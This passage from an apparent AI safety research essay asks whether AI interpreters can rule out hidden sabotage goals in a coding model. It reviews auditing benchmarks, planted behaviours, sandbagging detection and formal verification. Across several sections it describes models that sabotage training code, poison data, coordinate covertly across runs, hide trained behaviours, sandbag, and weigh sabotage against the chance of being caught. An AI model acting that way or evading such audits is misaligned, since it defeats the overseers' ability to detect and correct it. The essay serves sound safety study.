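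If *integrity* fails, the interpreter may pass every test and still give a false report about M. The interpreter might be a copy of M with the same goal, or its training might have rewarded reports that pleased the developer. AISI likewise asks that a human red team be well motivated as well as capable. Clymer and colleagues set two conditions for relying on AI advisers, competence and trustworthiness. They expect competence to be easy to verify by observing the advisers at work, but trustworthiness needs a separate argument.

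In principle, detection includes both faithfulness and integrity. If someone knew how often this interpreter would report this goal in M, the reasons for its failures wouldn't matter. But researchers can measure detection only on models whose goals they already know. Faithfulness and integrity serve to justify applying the result to M, and a high test score alone doesn't support either of them.

*Currency* can fail even if the examination was perfect, because the model may change afterwards. Balesni and colleagues make every argument from alignment depend on nobody later fine-tuning the model in a way that invalidates the result, stealing the weights or tampering with them. The company might well fine-tune M on its own code or give it a memory that lasts between sessions. Clymer and colleagues add that an AI system's preferences might drift over long periods of use, too slowly to notice during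 a short evaluation.

If *inference* fails, every local finding can still be correct. In each session, M was fixing the bug or trying to pass the tests, as the interpreter reported. The goal of outlasting its successors might exist only as a disposition that becomes a plan when M sees the right file. In that case, the sessions the interpreter read contained no trace of the goal, and measuring them better would not have helped.

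### How much the finding has to carry

If the clean result is the sole support for letting M work on the training code, all seven subclaims must hold at once. Modest doubts then add up quickly. Clymer and colleagues give the standard rule for claims that must hold together:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

If a reviewer gives each of the seven subclaims a 90% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that they all hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. This is the probability that the argument works, not the probability that M is harmless, since M may have no hidden goal even if the examination was worthless.

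The argument depends less on the interpreter if other evidence supports the same decision. Balesni and colleagues describe a comparable case in which an agent prepares training data inside an AI company and might poison it. For example, it could replace some payment addresses with its own, so that a later model sends money to the wrong place. In their scenario, the agent succeeds in about half of the simulated attacks, so the developer can't argue that it lacks the ability. The main argument has to rest on safeguards that a red team has tried to defeat, with evidence about the agent's alignment as additional support.

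Suppose M's company does something similar and reviews every change to the training code. This doesn't show that M has no hidden goal, but it does support the broader conclusion that M will not get away with sabotage. For supports of which only one has to hold, the rule is:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

If the interpretability argument has a 48% chance of holding, and the review would stop sabotage 80% of the time when that argument fails, the probability that at least one of them holds is about 90%. But if the same AI model does both the reviewing and the interpreting, it may well have the same blind spot in both roles. If the review then works only half the time when the interpretability argument fails, that probability drops to 74%. A developer with several supports for its safety case can tolerate a weaker interpreter, but has to explain why the supports would not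 fail together.

The safety case needs to assume the least about the interpreter when the interpreter only raises alarms that people investigate. For example, if it flags a session in which M seemed to be looking for files that nobody reviews, an engineer can read that session and inspect the code. Incomplete coverage and doubtful explanations matter less because the safety case can cite the engineer's findings instead of the interpreter's. The company mainly needs a false-alarm rate low enough for its engineers to keep investigating. A deceptive interpreter could waste their time, but it couldn't use its alarms to make them trust M.

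This works only if nobody treats a lack of alarms as evidence of safety. Balesni and colleagues end their detector design with the rule that a model is unlikely to be scheming if the detector flags few cases and those cases form no worrying pattern. A developer who applies this rule is treating the lack of alarms as evidence, and so needs all seven subclaims again.

### Is "goal" defined well enough?

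A further problem for the inference subclaim is that researchers do not agree on what it means for a language model to have a goal. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, argues more generally that it is unclear how to apply safety engineering methods to advanced AI, or whether they work there at all, because anyone who tries soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. Long says these are the problems of agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals.

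For M, it is not even obvious which system would have the goal. Safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. Long explains that they miss risks if the boundary is too tight and have to answer for risks they can't control if it is too wide. M's boundary could enclose the weights, a single session with its tools and memory, or all the copies of M working in the company.

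*Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) raises this question about a security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models had used an internal package manager as a message board to share discoveries between runs that were supposed to be independent. If copies of M left notes for one another in the repository, they could split a plan to sabotage version 4 across hundreds of sessions. An interpreter that examined one session at a time might never see enough of the plan to recognise it.

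It is also unclear what sort of fact a goal is. It could be something inside M that steers its behaviour, and an interpreter could then look for it if somebody knew what to look for. There has been some theoretical progress on what a capable agent must contain. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that an agent must contain a world model if it performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks. A world model here is a good estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

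The proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment and always acts the same way in the same state, which is a poor description of M in a large codebase. More importantly, the result is about what an agent can predict, and M needs to predict the effects of a change to the training code whether it wants to improve version 4 or ruin it.

Clymer and colleagues avoid the question of what is inside by defining preferences through behaviour. A system has preferences, on their definition, if it behaves approximately as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function U over outcomes. Such a system behaves acceptably as long as

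U(default) > U(unacceptable) × [1 − P(caught)] + U(caught) × P(caught)

Suppose M values ordinary work at 0.5, successful sabotage at 1 and getting caught at 0. With a 60% chance of getting caught, sabotage is worth 0.4 to M, so M does its work. With a 30% chance, sabotage is worth 0.7, so M plants the fault, though its preferences haven't changed. This definition is precise, but it makes the interpreter's job harder to describe, because U summarizes what M would do in many situations and need not correspond to any particular activation. Observers who see M only under close supervision can't work out U from its behavior, since a harmless model would behave the same way.

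The company could reply to Long by dropping the word "goal" and claiming only that M will not introduce serious faults into the training code for version 4 under the planned safeguards. Readers can understand that claim without a theory of agency. The company also wouldn't need to tell sabotage from honest mistakes, because it could set a limit on serious faults whatever their cause.

Several researchers had moved in this direction before Long's post. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues for a system's honesty and makes no claim about its goals. It relies on four claims: the system has become good at a debate game, being good at the game implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become significantly less honest during deployment, and the deployment can tolerate some errors. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith concentrates on "dangerous inputs",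 his term for situations in which an AI could succeed if it went rogue. He argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI whose motivations are very unlike a person's may still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

The narrower claim is easier to infer from evidence, but the evidence has to cover more situations. If the company could show that M had no goal of this kind, it would have a reason to expect good behaviour even in situations that nobody had tested. Without that, it needs evidence about each kind of situation it cares about. Dangerous inputs are the hardest to test, because a fully realistic test would give M a real chance to do harm. The first step in Carlsmith's plan is to get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and somebody then has to argue that it will also follow them on dangerous ones. The debate sketch relies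 on tolerance for errors, but M's company can't rely on it much if a single well-placed fault could affect everything that version 4 later does.

Long's objection is therefore serious for the top claim about M as it stands, but not for every use of the interpreter. Suppose the interpreter can identify the internal states that occur when M plants a fault when told to. The company can then check whether similar states occur when M edits the training code without such an instruction. It would still have to assume that spontaneous sabotage resembles sabotage on request, which is a large assumption. But researchers can test it on models they have trained to commit sabotage unprompted, and they don't need to agree first on what a goal is.

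## How often do AI interpreters find what is really there?

Researchers can measure an AI interpreter's success when they already know what it should find. They train a hidden behaviour into a model, have an AI investigator look for it, and count how often the investigator identifies it. Success rates in the main tests range from about 12% to about 60%, depending on the investigator's tools and how the researchers planted the behaviour. Access to the model's internals improved results in some of these tests, but had no effect or worsened them in others.

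### AuditBench

In the broadest test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each. One model always flattered the user, another favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another passed the tests for impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, while document training used 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them only good examples of evasive answers or by a harsher method that also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and suppression method.

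The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and configuration.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without touching the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied openings of texts, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. Five other tools were *white-box*, meaning that they read or changed activations. They included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, in which the tool adds a vector to the activations while the model answers. Their effect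 depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Milder | From 33.5% to 34.4% |
| Documents | Harsher | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | Harsher | 3.8 points lower |

These are averages over the five tools. One of them, steering the target towards honesty, lowered success to 22.3% across all 56 models. On the models in the last row, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A developer who tested only the models in the first row would conclude that white-box tools help. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which row a future frontier model would most resemble.

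Some of the failures may be due to the benchmark, because an investigator can't be expected to find a behaviour that the model barely has. AuditBench also has versions of its models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered these by how clearly each one showed its behaviour, then chose seven for the experiments in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The need for a filter suggests that some of the behaviours are faint, but they did not apply it to the Llama models behind the main results.

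The best later result on AuditBench comes from *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Shenoy and colleagues trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights that causes any of them to output a description of its own behaviour when prompted. Adding these weights to the AuditBench models raised the investigator's success rate to 59%. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, so the real improvement may be very small.

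A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better with the same tools, but which model to use is less clear. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten frontier agents on research with sparse autoencoders, and a different model led on each of its three measures.

### When the tool shows the answer and the agent misses it

Some AuditBench tools produced good evidence of the hidden behaviour when the researchers examined their output separately, but did not help the investigator find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

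When the investigator had to write the text openings itself, it never called the text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and it succeeded no more often than with chat alone. The version that reached 58.0% wrote the openings for it.

Noisy tools also distracted the investigator from approaches that would have worked. One tool supplied summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had held with the target. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with only chat. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which is not one of the 14 behaviours. Honesty steering failed in a similar way. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

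Finally, the investigator had to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. For a model that hard-coded test answers, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features were very close to the answer, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

The detection subclaim says that the interpreter would probably have reported a hidden goal if the model had one. To support it, a developer has to test the whole system that will produce the clean result, including the agent that decides what to measure and interprets the measurements. Showing that a tool's output contains the relevant information is not enough.

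### The hidden-motive game

Anthropic set a harder task when it tested the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text descriptions. The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in reward models. It had first learned from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (Fraser-Taliente et al.). Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish in its report that the target knew these were documented flaws in reward models, so listing the target's habits was not enough.

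Without access to the target's training data, the auditor won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. The NLA improved the auditor's chances at least fourfold, but the auditor still failed to identify the motive in at least 85% of runs, so an audit of this model would normally have reported no hidden motive.

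The conditions also favoured the NLA. Whether an NLA mentioned the motive depended on the layer it read, and the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, a hint that nobody auditing a new model would have. They also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because an earlier version had given too little. That seems fair, but it helps the NLA, which supplies that kind of evidence. Auditors with an NLA did better at finding the motive, but they did not find significantly more of the odd habits. When auditors could search the documents that had planted the motive, but no later training data, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

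An auditor who reads NLA descriptions must also allow for invented details. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. Before the second line began, the NLA description indicated that the model was planning to end it with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the description to say "mouse" and steered the model with the difference, the rhyme often changed to match. But the same description also quoted a line that was not in the prompt, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer". The advice to read for recurring themes comes from checking such claims against the text, which showed that thematic claims were true more often than specific details and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens.

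Later work has reduced invented claims, though not simply by training for longer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase in which a language model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially with little loss elsewhere. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Lek and colleagues slowed the growth of unsupported claims with a different training signal, based on the range of activations a description could fit.

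Ordinary training can make an NLA worse for auditing. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs on the small model Qwen3-8B, and every test score rose in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal when a text was written or what method the model used for a silent calculation.

### When the answer key is a published paper

Researchers can also give an AI a problem that human experts have already solved, instead of planting a behaviour. Haklay and colleagues collected six published analyses of *circuits*, groups of components that together perform a task such as completing an acronym. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, had to work out what each component does, and GPT-5 judged which of the published descriptions its answer matched.

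The agent agreed with the experts fairly often, but so did a baseline in which the same model received a fixed set of measurements and wrote its answer in one pass. Designing its own experiments therefore gave the agent no consistent advantage in the final score.

The agreement was also not good evidence that the agent had discovered anything. When Claude was asked about one of the six circuits without being given any measurements, it recited the components, their locations and their functions from memory. This was not apparent from its work as an investigator, because it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and gave imperfect answers.

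To find out how much the agent relied on its measurements, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them by degrees:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

As α rises from 0 to 1, the measurements go from genuine to worthless. The agent's performance fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so memory alone can't explain its success. Below 0.7 it changed little, either because the agent was relying on memory or because enough of the real pattern survived the noise.

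The human answers were not always right either. A published analysis labelled one component of the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reports such a discrepancy loses marks when the published label is the answer key.

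They therefore proposed a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) really do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. Each head has one part that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The researchers exchange each part separately between two heads and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

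dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between the model's predictions before and after the exchange and is zero if they are identical. A grouping of heads then gets a high score if heads are closer to members of their own group than to other heads, and a negative score if they are closer to another group. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five tasks tested. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, which was better than chance on every task but always below the experts.

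The swap test checks whether the agent grouped the right heads together, but not whether it described them correctly. If the agent correctly groups three heads that copy names and then describes them as detecting sarcasm, its score doesn't drop. This is the test's main weakness for a safety case, because the developer would be citing the descriptions. An agent that remembers the published grouping would also score well. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

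### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Tests with planted behaviours are useful for safety cases only if a planted behaviour is about as hard to find as one that a model acquired by accident. AuditBench suggested that the method of planting matters. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this more carefully by making the same behaviour equally strong in models that had learned it in different ways. Its 61 small models had learned to hold false beliefs about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in conversations about the military.

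An investigator using activation oracles identified the planted behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained new models to imitate the outputs of the first ones. The new models showed the behaviour about as strongly, but the investigator identified it only 16.3% of the time, and only 5.6% of the time when the imitated model had learned the behaviour from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers suggest that the usual way of planting a behaviour trains the model on stylistically unnatural text, which leaves a recognisable trace that an imitator does not inherit.

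They also tried planting behaviours more realistically, by working them into the data for a normal stage of the model's training. The investigator's success rate then averaged 10.8%. A hidden goal that arises by accident presumably arises during normal training, so 10.8% may be a better guide than 41.1%. Still, the models had about a billion parameters, and their quirks were harmless. The investigator could also compare each model with a version that lacked the behaviour, which developers of frontier models often don't have.

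Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours that models already had rather than planting them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in a user's code in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the names had misled the model. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict from the original transcript whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

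None of the tools improved the predictor's predictions. The result was the same for both target models, for predictors from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how the predictor used the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites this finding and describes making such tools useful to agents as an open challenge.

The likely explanation is that planted behaviours put something out of place into the activations. If researchers train a model to hide a secret word, the word shows up in the activations although it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever doesn't belong. The parameter names, by contrast, were already visible. The predictor needed to know that they caused the error, but the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

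A model that considers sabotage during an ordinary coding session may be closer to the secret-word case, since thoughts of sabotage would be out of place there. An investigator might then catch those thoughts even though it can't explain why a model misread a function. The experiment was also limited because its tools could read activations but not change them, and because anyone could settle its questions by editing the prompt and running the model again. Developers mostly want interpretability for questions they can't settle that way.

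Bazzani and Mossing found some information in activations that a model could not report directly. Qwen3-8B was better at naming the native language of an essay's writer when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the essay, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. An NLA may therefore be most useful when the target is the developer's strongest model, because no stronger model is available to read the transcript. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the NLA helped determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which fits what Karvonen and colleagues found.

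### How often do they raise a false alarm?

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and so does the target in the auditing game. These tests therefore measure sensitivity, the chance of reporting a problem that is there, but not the false-alarm rate. AuditBench also does not penalise wrong guesses, so an investigator that submitted the same ten common faults for every model would still score some hits.

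One of the few published false-alarm figures comes from the introspection adapters. Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to two models that *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on tests. It reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from these models and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not sandbag. The difference is useful because ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify the two models reliably. But a single report is weak evidence, because the adapter reports sandbagging about half as often in models that do not sandbag. On a reproduction of the reward-model target, the adapter also revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but never identified the motive behind them.

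Kane and colleagues show why a test needs models without the hidden behaviour. They trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the response, and five controls that never learned to. They tried ten ways of provoking the behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it. Both groups misbehaved, at rates the researchers couldn't tell apart. Without the controls, the provoked misbehaviour would have looked like a successful detection.

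Kane and colleagues' own method did separate the pairs. They trained a small fraction of each model's weights on blatant examples of the behaviour, and the models that already had it learned to show it faster. An auditor using this method needs some idea of which behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Will interpretability ever be reliable?

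Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that current lines of research will lead to a highly reliable way of detecting deception in AI systems much more capable than people. By "highly reliable" Nanda means perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Nanda used to accept the argument that a deceptive AI can fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal computation, but now thinks that people who argue this hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either.

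The experiments have already shown some of the reasons. The tools miss things, and there is usually no known answer to check their results against. Nanda adds that models seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure, and that a capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools can't read. Applying the tools to a large model will also take a lot of work by language models, which introduces more errors.

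When researchers find no deception in a model, the most serious difficulty is proving that there is none. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of what the model computes would be enough, or whether they would need 99.99%. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out, but allows that very large numbers of AI researchers might find methods that people can't foresee.

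The results since then can't prove or disprove a forecast about future methods, but they give no reason to expect 99.9% soon. The most successful tools on AuditBench still missed about two in five planted behaviours.

Nanda nevertheless wants developers to use interpretability as one layer among several. A weak check is still worth having if it fails in different cases from the others. Simple detectors that read activations use little enough compute to run all the time, and they can trigger a more compute-intensive check when they find something. Researchers can also steer a model away from the belief that it is in a test, which makes the behavioural test more informative. And when a model does something strange, interpretability may suggest an explanation that people can verify by other means.

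How much this adds depends on whether the tools reveal anything the other checks would miss. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, such as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in Russian because of faulty training data. They found that a language model could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Guessing is easier when the answer is already known to be simple, so the NLA may still have saved the investigators time. The auditing game is better evidence that an NLA can reveal something new, because auditors without one almost never found the motive, though researchers had planted it.

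## Can people check the evidence without trusting the interpreter?

A reviewer can rely on a finding from an unreliable interpreter if the finding comes with evidence that a person can check independently. Programmers have used this principle for decades. Some interpretability findings can meet the same standard, but most of these show that something is present in a model, while a safety case usually needs to show that something is absent.

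### Answers that come with a witness

Suppose a school wants to split its pupils between two exam rooms so that no two friends share a room. An ordinary program outputs only a yes or no on whether such a split is possible, and the school has to trust it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) recommends programs that also return a *witness*, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check.

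If the answer is yes, the witness is the colouring itself, which the school can check by going through the friendships one by one. If the answer is no, the witness is an odd cycle, such as five pupils in a ring who are each friends with the next. The rooms would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of pupils. To find the witness, the program colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red, and so on. If both ends of a line get the same colour, the program traces each end back to the starting point, and the two paths together with that line give an odd cycle.

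To check the answer, the school doesn't need to know how the program works or that every impossible case contains an odd cycle. A second program can do the checking, and it is so short that people may be able to prove it correct even when the main program is too complicated for that. If a bug in the main program produces a bad witness, the checker rejects it.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, applies a similar idea to software from untrusted sources. The supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys a safety policy, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the code (Andric, 2025, *BlockCert*).

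People can accept a mathematical proof from an AI system without trusting the system if the proof is written in Lean, a proof language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026) reports that a wrong certificate makes the proof fail but cannot produce a false theorem. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used AI tools to write Lean versions of their proofs, and readers don't have to trust those tools. Someone still has to read the theorem, because the kernel doesn't check whether it is the one people wanted to prove.

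### What a reviewer can rerun

An interpreter's finding is usually a claim such as "this state represents a missing file", and there is no program that can check such claims the way a proof checker checks a proof. But the interpreter can supply other evidence that people can check.

The simplest evidence to check is a record of the exact inputs and activations behind the finding. Anyone with the weights can run the same inputs and compare the numbers. Andric automated this for models of up to about three billion parameters, with certificates that contain digital fingerprints of the files and a program that recomputes the results. But the certificates are very little evidence of what the activations mean. The "extracted" parts of the model are copies of its own weights run by different software, so a small error mainly shows that the copying worked. One set of certificates for GPT-2 covered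 only two prompts. Andric presents them as evidence about the recorded prompts, not as a guarantee for other inputs.

People can test an interpretation directly by rerunning an intervention. For example, anyone with access to Claude Haiku 3.5 could repeat the experiment that changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Reviewers can also test a claim on new material. Haklay and colleagues checked the published label of the "previous-token head" using only the model and 150 texts, so they didn't have to trust the AI agent that had first questioned the label.

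Writing down predictions before a test protects against explanations that fit only the data they came from. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, looked for small circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket in a model the size of GPT-2, and fixed the test prompts and pass marks in advance. On new prompts, the small circuits were repeatedly close to exact but fell short. For brackets, the extracted circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. Without a preset pass mark, a researcher could easily have reported the near misses as successes.

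A full log of the experiments helps a reviewer see which hypotheses the interpreter dropped and which results it left out. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls, which are too many for most reviewers to read but easy to sample. In their system, a separate program runs the experiments that the agent requests. That program should also keep the log, because if the interpreter kept it, the reviewer would have to trust the interpreter.

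### Proofs about very small models

A formal bound on a model's behaviour comes closest to interpretability evidence that people can check without trusting the interpreter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved such bounds for 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Each model's task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

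Each proof has two parts. A program C reads a model's weights and computes a number. A mathematical argument, written once, then shows that for any weights at all

C(weights) ≤ the model's true average accuracy

Running C on a particular model therefore gives an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by how much arithmetic C needs. The simplest version of C requires no understanding of the model, because it runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Shorter proofs use an explanation of how the model works, in which the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to.

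| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler inputs with at most three different numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation to skip most of those too | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The explanation can come from anyone, including an AI that the reviewer distrusts, because a wrong explanation weakens the bound without making it false (some of the attempted proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million). Gross argues in the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025) that this makes proofs a good target for an AI interpreter. People can grade a proof by its length and the tightness of its bound, but it is hard to know how far to trust an AI's labels for neurons. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, as long as checking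 it is quick.

The main obstacle is noise. A network contains many small effects that cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, each simplification introduced only a small error, but the worst-case combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound useless.

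A bound also needs a formal definition of success. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of sabotage in a code repository.

### What has scaled since

Gross estimated in the interview that running every input takes about a minute for four numbers but would take roughly as much computing as training GPT-4 for 20 numbers. Larger models therefore need proofs based on better explanations. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave one for a multilayer perceptron, a common type of layer that the earlier models lacked, though the task was still simple arithmetic.

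Other researchers have worked with larger models by proving less about them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) study image models and find circuits whose output provably stays close to the full model's throughout a continuous region of inputs. They feed the same input to the circuit and the full model, and a verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount in that region.

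Somani proved that a circuit with three connections chooses the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and the checks took 67 seconds. But Somani had first removed the model's normalisation layers and replaced some attention heads with small programs that a person can read. The proof applies to this rebuilt model, so it would not help a developer who needs evidence about the original.

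Without changing GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff bounded the error of its sparse autoencoders when synonyms replace words in a sentence. They could do this only one layer at a time, and the autoencoders became less accurate in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder cut its error bound by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 after the rewording.

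The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried replacing proofs with estimates. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method sometimes beat ordinary sampling by a factor of more than 100. But an estimate, unlike a proof, can be wrong, and those networks had random weights rather than trained ones.

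Trained networks are much harder. The largest *AlgZoo* model that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described models of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully. Nobody is close to a useful formal bound on what a frontier model would do inside a company.

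### Why absence is harder to show

One experiment can support the claim that a particular component stores the file name. A person changes the component and sees whether the model opens a different file. The claim that no component stores a plan to sabotage version 4 is harder to check, because it covers everything the interpreter examined, skipped or misread, which is too much for a single experiment to test.

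Somani's results illustrate the difference. For each of the three connections in the circuit, the verifier found 640 prompts on which deleting that connection changes the model's answer, and anyone can test one of them. But Somani does not claim that the rest of the model has no other way of doing the same job, and it may well have one. In an earlier experiment on a model with only about 8,000 parameters, Somani replaced an attention head with a small program and retrained the model, which recovered its performance by bypassing the program.

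Redundancy can hide a mechanism from anyone who tests components one at a time. If two attention heads both carry a plan, deleting either one may change nothing because the other still works. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs to test and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible combinations of heads. A plan could also be spread across parts of the model other than attention heads.

Absence can still have a short witness if the search space is small enough. Somani's verifier checked all 1,280 prompts on the list, so it could show that none of them gets the wrong answer. An odd cycle can show absence even when the search space is large. With 30 pupils, there are about a billion ways to assign them to the two rooms, and a single odd cycle rules out all of them. This works because mathematicians know exactly what makes a division into two rooms impossible. With three rooms, nobody knows a short witness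 that works for every impossible case. Nor does anyone know what a person could point to in a model's weights that would rule out every hidden goal.

The company that wants to use model M could claim only that the interpreter's descriptions of 5,000 sessions, at certain layers and tokens, never mention sabotage. Anyone can check that by searching the text. Any conclusion about M itself, however, also depends on the detection subclaim, which is supported by a success rate on test models. A reviewer can measure that rate again, but it doesn't let them check the conclusion about M directly.

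### Who chooses the checks?

A well-made artifact can persuade people without being true. Ladner and Althoff describe an extreme case in which an interpretable stand-in for the model activates the same harmless features whatever the input. It would get a perfect score on a test of whether its features stay the same when the input is reworded, even if the model were dangerous. They also cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that automated explanations of features score about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. A reviewer may therefore be reassured by labelled features, high scores and a certificate that would have looked much the same for a network that had learned nothing.

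The best protection is for the reviewer to choose the checks after the interpreter has committed to an explanation. Suppose the interpreter supports its description "checking the training code for errors" with ten sessions in which M found an error. Those sessions would fit equally well if M were looking for a place to plant a fault. The reviewer could instead ask the interpreter for a prediction about an error-free file that nobody else will review.

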